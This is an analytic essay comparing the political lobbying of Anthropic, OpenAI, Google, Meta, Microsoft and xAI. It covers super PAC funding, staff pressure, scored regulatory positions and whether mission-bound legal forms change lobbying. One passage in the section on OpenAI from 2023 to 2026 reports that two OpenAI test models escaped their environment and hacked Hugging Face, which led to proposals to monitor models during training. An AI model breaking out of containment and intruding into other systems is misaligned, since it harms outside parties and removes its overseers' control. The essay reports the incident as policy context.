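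Brockman linked his donations to OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity, according to a longform.social summary of a *Wired* interview. If the summary is accurate, he used the mission to justify funding a group that opposed the legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Anthropic's stated purpose is very similar, yet its employees gave millions to the rival network. People who believe in such a broad purpose can take either side in a fight over regulation.

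### Did OpenAI have a say in the network?

Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI, the network's nonprofit. On 3 May 2026 he texted Transformer that four entities, including OpenAI, funded his project. Asked later how the network's leaders divided the work, he said that "the corporate funders all have a say" but that they dealt directly with Vlasto and Zac Moffatt.

OpenAI and Leading the Future both contradicted him. OpenAI said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it. Leading the Future said that OpenAI had never given money to any part of the network, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made its decisions. The super PACs' federal filings support these denials but do not cover donations to Build American AI.

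Leamer was probably treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's. A false denial would have been a serious risk for OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Leamer had no obvious reason to invent a corporate donor. His messages still matter, because somebody who believes OpenAI has a say may try to please it without being told to.

The network moved toward OpenAI's position. In 2025 it ran a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. After OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit law, SB 315, in May 2026, Build American AI endorsed it too, and Leading the Future endorsed the RAISE Act.

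But the match was far from complete. On 28 May, Build American AI said it supported Illinois's SB 315 but warned that the bill's outside audits could become "politicized or ineffective". OpenAI had already endorsed the bill, whose main addition to other states' laws was those audits. If OpenAI had controlled the nonprofit, it probably would not have wanted this criticism. Andreessen Horowitz had given the network twice as much as the Brockmans, and another group that the firm backs opposed both SB 315 and the RAISE Act. OpenAI's influence on the network, if it had any, was therefore limited.

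### Staff objections and the June statement

In May 2026, OpenAI employees complained to the global affairs team about the company's links to Leading the Future and some of its own policy actions. One of them told Transformer about a tense meeting at which staff pressed Lehane to clarify OpenAI's connection to the super PAC.

Employees were also disappointed that OpenAI had supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. OpenAI disowned the liability shield and endorsed SB 315 that same month. Staff pressure and public criticism of SB 3444 are therefore plausible reasons for the reversal. This is the best evidence that employees changed OpenAI's position on a bill, but it rests mostly on timing. It is not known who at OpenAI approved the change.

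*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had signed OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, previewed a public statement to employees. The statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (OpenAI, 2026), said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also said that the company had made no donations to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, had no employee-funded PAC, and neither directed Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations.

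Some employees were pleased. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, pointed out that they could now show the post to congressional staff. That suggests the post was useful for lobbying as well as for morale, because OpenAI's policy team could not easily argue for safety rules in Congress while people there thought Leading the Future spoke for the company.

Nothing in the statement is known to be false. It said that employees were free to advise political organisations in a personal capacity, but left out the important fact that the head of OpenAI's policy work had advised on setting up this one. OpenAI also asked people to judge its views by what it said and did publicly, which is a poor test when the executive in charge of its public positions has privately helped plan a political group.

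### The cancelled gift

Leading the Future had announced that the Brockmans would give $50 million in total. In February 2026 it said the second half would arrive by the end of March, but the money never came. Ten days after OpenAI's statement, Brockman told employees in a Slack message that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. The *New York Times* obtained the message and reported it on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

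Lovely credits employees with forcing Brockman to back down. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it has an obvious interest in saying so. Brockman's explanation to staff supports both accounts. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes him as saying he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship".

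Staff pressure may not be the whole explanation, because the money was already late at the end of March, several weeks before the meeting with Lehane. Brockman may have been hesitating for other reasons, or employees may have started complaining earlier than reported. Brockman also told an interviewer in May that he did not agree with all the group's spending decisions.

Brockman did not announce the decision, so for more than three months politicians had reason to think that Leading the Future would receive another $25 million. If the network's money influenced legislators partly by frightening them, cancelling the gift privately left much of the threat in place. Losing the gift probably did little to limit the group's spending either, since Stan reports that Leading the Future was not short of money.

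Some OpenAI employees gave money to the side opposing Brockman's. In July, a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) had reported the super PAC's launch the month before. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) found that OpenAI's top-donating employees had also given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores and groups backing him. Brockman's money was helping to pay for the campaign against Bores at the time.

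The $200,000 was less than 1 per cent of what the Brockmans had given, so it could do little to offset their money. It is better evidence of dissent than anonymous complaints, because the donors spent their own money. But large political donors are not typical employees, so their gifts are little evidence of what most of OpenAI's staff wanted.

### Altman's remark and Brockman's position

Altman told *Politico* in October that AI companies' political spending was clearly not working. In the full interview, available in Russian translation as ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), he doubted that money would improve the public's view of AI and said the industry had to solve the problems that worried people. He also tried to distance OpenAI from the investors who were spending heavily to block strict rules. *Politico* reported that OpenAI's lobbyists were increasingly following Anthropic's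 in supporting new safety requirements.

*OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) somewhat overstates Altman's remark by presenting it as an admission of failure, since OpenAI says it donated nothing. Altman objected mainly that the spending was ineffective, not that its aims were wrong, and he still described his preferred approach to regulation as softer than Anthropic's. He spoke nearly four months after Brockman told staff that he would not give more, so the interview is not evidence that Altman made that decision.

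Brockman meanwhile became more powerful within OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported in August that he was getting more involved at every level of the company as several senior executives left. In September he signed the White House accord on OpenAI's behalf, promising to work with independent auditors. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance told Rozen that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" after setting up a super PAC to oppose its supporters. That is a fair criticism of Brockman's conduct in 2025, but less so of his position by the time he signed. He had not publicly explained the change.

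Brockman and his wife supplied a third of the lead super PAC's money, and he also had the authority to make safety promises for OpenAI. Employees and legislators could reasonably see a connection between the gift and that authority, though OpenAI may be right that the gift was legally his own.

### OpenAI's board and Foundation

Transformer's account and the June statement describe executives, employees and outside political operatives, but neither mentions OpenAI's board of directors or the OpenAI Foundation. Altman is a possible link to the two boards because he sat on both when the present structure began, but his public remarks do not show what the other directors thought.

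It is therefore not publicly known whether the directors discussed Leading the Future, the opposition to SB 1047 or the later support for SB 315. They could have acted without leaving a public record. For example, a director worried about OpenAI's reputation before a share sale might have telephoned Altman and asked him to distance the company from the super PAC, and the public would have seen only the June statement.

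Employees' choices about where to complain offer some indirect evidence. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote an open letter to its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, appealed to them because they had "oversight responsibility for safety". The employees unhappy about lobbying had gone to Lehane, the executive in charge of it. They may have regarded lobbying as a matter for management, although some could also have written to directors privately.

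OpenAI's nonprofit had no publicly recorded role in the clearest dispute over the company's politics. This is only weak evidence against the idea that nonprofit control routinely shapes the company's lobbying, because boards rarely publish their discussions.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's public statements show who spoke for the company, but not who decided its positions. Dario Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark and senior policy staff all commented publicly on particular bills. Presumably the founders set the general line and the policy staff worked out the details, as in most companies.

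It is not publicly known who at Anthropic approved the conditional position on SB 1047, the endorsement of SB 53 or the two $20 million gifts to Public First Action. A chief executive might be able to make such a gift alone or might need the board's approval, depending on internal rules that Anthropic has not published. The gifts do not show that Anthropic's mission-bound structure caused the decision to give, whoever approved them.

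It is also unclear whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust took part in Anthropic's decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53. Its appointees were a minority of the board in 2024 and 2025, so they could not have imposed a position by voting together, though they could have influenced other directors. Tino Cuéllar, who co-led the group whose advice shaped SB 53, became a trustee only in January 2026, four months after Anthropic had endorsed the bill.

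Anthropic's positions on regulation did not consistently become stricter as the Trust gained seats. The company published demanding terms for federal law in June 2026, the year Trust appointees became a majority, but by October it was circulating a much weaker bill. This suggests that the Trust was not the main reason for Anthropic's support for regulation. It is a rough test, because a director elected by the Trust does not necessarily want stricter AI laws, and one of the Trust's seats was empty that month. The sequence fits better with founders and policy staff adjusting their aims to what they thought Congress would pass.

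Pho and Waldron describe Anthropic's workers and executives as walking "in lockstep" in their political giving. This agreement may be one reason less is known about Anthropic's decisions. Employees have little reason to leak details of a meeting where everyone agreed, and reporters are more likely to write about an angry one. Reporting based on leaks will therefore tend to make OpenAI look divided and Anthropic look united, even if Anthropic's staff argued just as hard over particular bills.

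The dismissed OpenAI researchers wrote that the handling of their cases had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company answered them with an internal memo and a public statement. If employees do become more cautious, the public will hear fewer accounts of later disputes, and OpenAI could look more united than it is.

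### The 2024 employee letters

Two years earlier, employees of both kinds of company had supported SB 1047 together. On 9 September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI published an open letter asking Newsom to sign the bill. They argued that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that companies could reasonably test for such dangers and guard against them. They wrote as individuals and were a tiny share of the people who had worked at the five companies.

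Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had told Wiener that it opposed the bill. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, had quickly responded with a letter complaining that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. OpenAI did not withdraw its opposition after either letter.

In a separate letter from June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind warned that AI companies were hiding dangers from the public (Burga, 2024, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*). The letter called for protection for people who raise concerns. It did not endorse a bill, although SB 1047's whistleblower rules would have met part of that demand.

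OpenAI was under nonprofit control both in 2024, when employees failed to change its position on SB 1047, and in 2026, when they seem to have had more success. Nonprofit control therefore cannot explain the difference. In 2026 the company was preparing to sell shares, the public had turned against the industry, and Anthropic was an obvious place for dissatisfied staff to go. The employees also asked for less, since distancing the company from an unpopular super PAC is a much smaller concession than accepting a law it has fought.

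### Staff pressure at conventional companies

It is also unclear who decided the position of Google, Meta or xAI on each bill. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk control their companies and could presumably decide any position they cared about. But Musk endorsed SB 1047 in his own name while xAI filed nothing, so even a controlling founder's opinion does not always become company lobbying. Employees of all three companies signed the 2024 letter, but their signatures do not show how much disagreement there was inside those companies.

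Staff can also change a conventional company's conduct, as they did at Google in 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI helped analyse drone footage, and Google then decided not to renew the contract. The dispute was about a product, not lobbying, but the employees used much the same pressure as OpenAI's staff did eight years later.

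OpenAI's mission may still have made such pressure more likely by attracting people who care about safety. The three dismissed researchers wrote that the mission had been "central to our lives" and that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. If people like them persuaded the company to drop the liability shield, the mission affected its lobbying whether or not a director intervened.

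But that influence need not depend on a legal device. The Google employees who opposed Project Maven appealed to the company's motto, "Don't Be Evil". A public promise alone can attract idealistic staff, though a legal commitment may make the promise more believable. Staff who believe in a mission also do not always defend the body meant to protect it. In 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the nonprofit's board.

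## Comparing the companies side by side

This section compares what six frontier developers did about the same five matters, since outsiders cannot see most of what happened inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI were mission-bound throughout. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were conventional companies by the time most developers wrote to California's lawmakers about SB 1047. The comparison leaves out Mistral because it took no known position on the American bills.

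### Scoring five decisions

A company scores +1 for an action that made safety rules stronger or more likely to take effect, and −1 for one that made them weaker or less likely to take effect. It scores 0 if it did neither or if its aim is unclear. Letters to officials, registered positions, formal endorsements, signatures, lobbying and payments count, but remarks to the press do not, nor do executives' personal posts and donations. A trade association's stance counts only if the company took no action of its own and one of its executives helped lead the association.

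| Developer | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 | Preemption, 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Company's political money | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +1: weak support | +1: endorsed | +1: opposed the moratorium | +1: signed | +1: $40m to Public First Action | +5 |
| OpenAI | −1: opposed | −1: asked for a way round it | −1: wanted relief from state laws | +1: signed | 0: none known | −2 |
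| Google | −1: opposed unless amended | −1: through TechNet | −1: wanted preemption | +1: signed | 0: none known | −2 |
| Meta | −1: critical letter | 0: press comments only | −1: wanted preemption | −1: refused | 0: $65m, aims unclear | −3 |
| Microsoft | 0: side not established | 0: no known act | −1: through lobbyists | +1: signed | 0: none known | 0 |
| xAI | 0: Musk's own post | 0: no known act | 0: no known act | +½: one chapter | 0: none known | +½ |

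Two of the preemption scores are based on records that the Future of Life Institute collected. The institute found that Anthropic lobbied against the budget bill containing the moratorium, which supports the company's score along with Dario Amodei's op-ed. It also cites Meta's submission to the federal government as evidence that Meta wanted preemption. Microsoft's score is less certain because it depends on a single report about its lobbyists.

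The mission-bound companies average +1.5 and the conventional ones about −1.1, but Anthropic accounts for the whole difference. OpenAI's total of −2 is below the conventional average, and its scores match Google's on every decision.

The totals are crude because they give a signature the same weight as a $40 million gift, and a company can score well by staying silent. xAI ranks above OpenAI and Google because it did almost nothing, which doesn't make it a stronger supporter of regulation.

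### How other scorecards coded the same facts

The Future of Life Institute has graded AI companies on safety since 2024. For the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and xAI and Mistral an F. The index does not cover Microsoft.

The two mission-bound companies came first and second, but these grades are poor evidence about lobbying. Policy engagement is only one of the index's 37 indicators. Another indicator covers company structure and mandate, so Anthropic and OpenAI can earn marks for the legal forms whose effects we are trying to assess. In the area that includes policy engagement, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both got a B−. The institute advised both to bring their policy positions into line with their stated commitments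 to safety.

AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks what AI companies do about safety, has recorded the developers' positions on many of the same bills. The two scorecards agree on most of the facts but differ on some important ones.

| Position | Future of Life Institute | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on the final SB 1047 | Cautious support | Neutral |
| OpenAI on SB 53 | No public stance | Opposed |
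| Meta on SB 53 | No public stance | Mild praise after the legislature passed it |
| Anthropic on the RAISE Act | None recorded | Criticism from Jack Clark |

The disagreement about OpenAI's position on SB 53 comes from Chris Lehane's letter of August 2025, which proposed that European or federal commitments should satisfy California's rules. Because the letter did not name SB 53, the Future of Life Institute filed it under preemption and recorded no stance on the bill. AI Lab Watch counted OpenAI as an opponent because of what the proposal would have done to SB 53. At the time, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* similarly interpreted the letter as a request for a free pass to ignore California's rules.

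Later evidence mostly supports AI Lab Watch. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, states that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53. OpenAI also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on the bill, for "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. The subpoena suggests that OpenAI cared a good deal about the bill, though it doesn't establish the company's position. Some press accounts need to be read with care. For example, Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates OpenAI's opposition to SB 53 to 2024, when the bill was SB 1047.

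Neither scorecard comes from a neutral party. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists both the Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch among SB 53's registered supporters. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, sat on the institute's panel of experts, and an Encode group was one of the bill's sponsors. The institute still chose the milder label for OpenAI, though the bill's supporters might be expected to judge its opponents harshly.

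*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) also compares the companies, examining what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have recently said about regulation. It is useful for learning what the companies ask for, but a study of statements cannot separate a company's position from its tone.

### Similar forms, different positions

Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on SB 1047, on SB 53 and on preemption in 2025. Of the five decisions, they agreed only on signing the European Code, which Google and Microsoft also signed.

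The two companies' governance makes the difference in their lobbying harder to explain by legal form. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit had more formal control over OpenAI than the Trust had over Anthropic. If tighter control led companies to support stricter regulation, OpenAI should have supported stricter regulation than Anthropic did.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed Illinois's audit law in May 2026, but they soon disagreed again, this time over a Massachusetts Senate proposal. The proposal would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, whereas Illinois requires an audit once a year. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported in September that the proposal had divided Anthropic from the other two, with OpenAI again on Google's side.

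In Congress, OpenAI may even have supported stricter rules than Anthropic that autumn. In September it endorsed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A month later the public learned that Anthropic had been giving lawmakers a weaker bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported one description of safety advocates as "viscerally angry". Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that Anthropic, which had a reputation for promoting safety, was on the defensive.

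OpenAI gave up less by endorsing the bill than this contrast suggests. In September the bill still included preemption, and since 2024 OpenAI had wanted national rules in place of state ones. Anthropic has also kept asking for federal regulation. On 1 December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei had written a new letter proposing rules for every frontier developer, and that his proposals had been received coldly outside Anthropic.

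### Different forms, similar positions

OpenAI, Google and Meta all wanted federal law to override state AI laws in 2025, and each warned that differing state rules would make compliance harder or slow innovation. AI Lab Watch also counts all three as supporters of a moratorium on state laws. OpenAI was under nonprofit control, while Google and Meta were ordinary listed companies.

They shared a commercial interest in this despite their different businesses, because every large developer, including Anthropic, saves money with fewer sets of rules to follow. Compliance costs therefore don't easily explain Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium, though the company could have expected state laws to restrain its competitors.

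### Musk's support for SB 1047

Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 is the hardest act to score. xAI gets a 0 under the rule because Musk posted in his own name, and the same rule keeps Greg Brockman's donations out of OpenAI's score. But Musk, unlike Brockman at OpenAI, controlled his company. One could reasonably argue that legislators learn as much from a controlling founder's public endorsement as they would from a company letter.

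If xAI is scored +1, SB 1047 had one mission-bound supporter and one conventional supporter, and the link between legal form and support becomes much weaker. xAI counts as conventional because it had already dropped the benefit corporation status it had when Musk founded it the year before. It may still have been mission-bound in spirit, but that would not be evidence about legal form.

### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

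OpenAI is the best test of whether changing a company's corporate form changes its lobbying, because Sam Altman led it before and after it became a public benefit corporation.

| Date | Legal form | What OpenAI or Altman asked for |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Nonprofit control, capped profit | Federal licensing and outside audits |
| August 2024 | Nonprofit control, capped profit | Federal rules in place of SB 1047 |
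| March–August 2025 | Nonprofit control, capped profit | Relief from state laws; a way round California's duties |
| April 2026 | Nonprofit control, PBC | An Illinois bill with a liability shield |
| May 2026 | Nonprofit control, PBC | Illinois's audits, without the shield |
| August 2026 | Nonprofit control, PBC | A stronger SB 53 |
| September 2026 | Nonprofit control, PBC | The FRONTIER Act; mandatory national rules with tests before release |

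OpenAI's support for strict rules fell after 2023 and recovered in 2026. Its support for licensing was lowest in 2025, when Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. By September 2026, OpenAI was asking Congress for "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The phrase suggests that a model would have to pass tests before release, which is close to what Altman had asked for in 2023.

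Neither turn coincided with OpenAI's conversion to a PBC in October 2025. An accident in July 2026 better explains part of the later change. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this because the law defines incidents narrowly. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other companies' systems. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity during development.

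This went further than OpenAI had wanted states to go five weeks earlier. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) had urged states to copy one another's laws on safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and warned them against "policy creep". He called this strategy "reverse federalism" because matching state laws would become a national standard in practice.

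OpenAI may also have had self-interested reasons for its August request. It had already begun building the safeguards it wanted the law to require, at what it called "great cost". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, although he thought they might also be necessary. SB 53's revenue threshold weakens his point about smaller competitors, but a rule that covered rivals such as Google and xAI could still help OpenAI.

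The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* points out that the request also came in the last days of California's legislative session, leaving little time to pass it. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor models in training if the amendments failed. Calvin welcomed the proposal but found OpenAI's statement about supporting SB 53 "a little funny", given the company's behavior in 2025.

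Through all these turns, OpenAI has consistently wanted a single set of rules, preferably a federal one. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, draws attention to this concern with who makes the rules. In September 2026, OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks on a law that would override state laws, according to Gold and Wu (2026) in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*. Its view of how strict the single set of rules should be changed under both of its legal forms.

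### What six companies can prove

Two of the six developers are mission-bound. If legal form had no effect on lobbying and one developer, chosen at random, endorsed a bill, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was mission-bound. Anthropic's lone endorsement of SB 53 is therefore very weak evidence that legal form matters.

This comparison would give the strongest evidence that legal form affects lobbying if both mission-bound companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed a bill and none of the other four did. But six companies can form 15 pairs, so if two endorsed a bill at random, they would be Anthropic and OpenAI one time in 15. That is about 7 per cent, above the 5 per cent threshold researchers usually use for statistical significance.

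Illinois's SB 315 came close to this ideal case. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and no conventional developer is known to have done so. The Future of Life Institute counts Google and Meta as opponents because their trade association, CCIA, opposed the bill. Even this split could easily be luck. If the comparison included a seventh developer that also stayed out, the probability of the split arising by chance would fall to one in 21, just under 5 per cent. The result is not firm, because its strength depends on whether a company such as Amazon is counted.

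Looking at more bills does not solve the problem, because the same founders led Anthropic throughout and its positions on different bills are not independent. If Anthropic alone had backed five bills, its five positions would be closer to one observation than to five. Multiplying one third by itself five times, to get a probability of 1 in 243, would wrongly treat each endorsement as independent.

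Anthropic and OpenAI have a combined score of +3 in the first table. If legal form mattered a great deal, few other pairs should score as high, but Anthropic and Google also score +3, Anthropic and Microsoft score +5, and Anthropic and xAI score +5½. Four of the 15 pairs (27 per cent) score at least +3, and all four include Anthropic.

Changing two doubtful scores would alter the result for SB 1047 but barely affect the overall comparison. AI Lab Watch considers Anthropic neutral on the final bill, which would lower its score from +1 to 0. Counting Musk's post as xAI's would raise xAI's score from 0 to +1. With both changes, the bill's only supporter among the developers would be xAI, a conventional company, instead of Anthropic, a mission-bound one. Overall, Anthropic and OpenAI would together score +2, and four of the 15 pairs would still score at least that high.

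Scoring the doubtful cases differently helps the mission-bound companies slightly. If OpenAI gets a 0 on SB 53, as the Future of Life Institute's label implies, and xAI keeps the +1 for Musk's post, Anthropic and OpenAI together score +4. Three of the 15 possible pairs of companies (20 per cent) would reach that total. OpenAI would no longer match Google exactly, but would still be far closer to Google than to Anthropic.

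Founders choose their company's legal form, but these calculations also assume it is assigned at random. Even a comparison of 60 companies might therefore only show that people who want regulation also like public benefit corporations. A better test would follow many companies as they changed form under the same leaders, but so far only OpenAI and xAI have made such a change.

### Which explanations held up

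Legal duty was the weakest explanation. If it shaped lobbying, a company's positions should have changed when it gained or lost a mission device. But OpenAI's positions stayed the same for half a year after it became a PBC, and Musk endorsed SB 1047 after xAI had given up its benefit status. Companies with a mission device should also have accepted burdens that others would refuse. Anthropic sometimes did, but the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic and OpenAI, like Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development on their own. Legal duty could still have influenced Anthropic, whose form has not changed enough to test the idea.

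Founders' beliefs explain Anthropic's lobbying best. Its leaders supported disclosure and liability for poor safety plans from 2024, regardless of how the Trust's seats were filled, and opposed the Illinois shield that would have protected their own company. Founders' beliefs also explain Musk's post, and they fit Meta's record, since Mark Zuckerberg has been one of the most prominent sceptics of warnings about existential risk.

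A company's lobbying seems to reflect the beliefs of whoever controls that lobbying. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis often talks about extreme risks, while Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Google's lobbying was much closer to Pichai's view. Altman is the main difficulty for this explanation, because either his beliefs about licensing changed twice in about three years or something else decided what OpenAI asked for. Arthur Mensch of Mistral also fits poorly, because he calls warnings about extreme risk a distraction, yet his company signed the European Code's safety chapter.

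The prediction about staff and investors was half right. Staff complaints probably helped change OpenAI's position in the spring of 2026. The prediction also held that companies would soften their positions as investors' money came in, but OpenAI's became stricter within three months of announcing $110 billion of new investment. Anthropic, however, circulated its weak federal bill in the weeks before its shares began trading. That timing is consistent with pressure from investors, although the company also had reason to fear an unfriendly government.

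Companies backed rules they already met, as expected from their commercial interests. Anthropic supported SB 53, and OpenAI supported rules on children's chatbots and on monitoring during training. But commercial interest cannot explain why only Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and it explains what companies opposed better than what they supported.

Business model was the best predictor of how the companies other than Anthropic acted. It predicted that Meta would resist responsibility for altered models. It also predicted that OpenAI and Google, which both had closed models and huge consumer products, would act alike, as they did on all five scored decisions and again in Massachusetts. It did not predict that Mistral would sign the Code despite its open weights, or that OpenAI would back the Illinois audits without Google. It also does not explain why Anthropic, whose models were closed too, supported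 binding state laws early.

As expected, the government of the day mostly explains when the companies' positions changed. OpenAI asked for the lightest federal rules in 2025, when the White House wanted few rules, and for stricter ones after the administration took up model testing in 2026. Anthropic is again the exception. It opposed the moratorium while the president's party was pushing it, and it kept funding a campaign for stronger rules while it was in court with the Pentagon.
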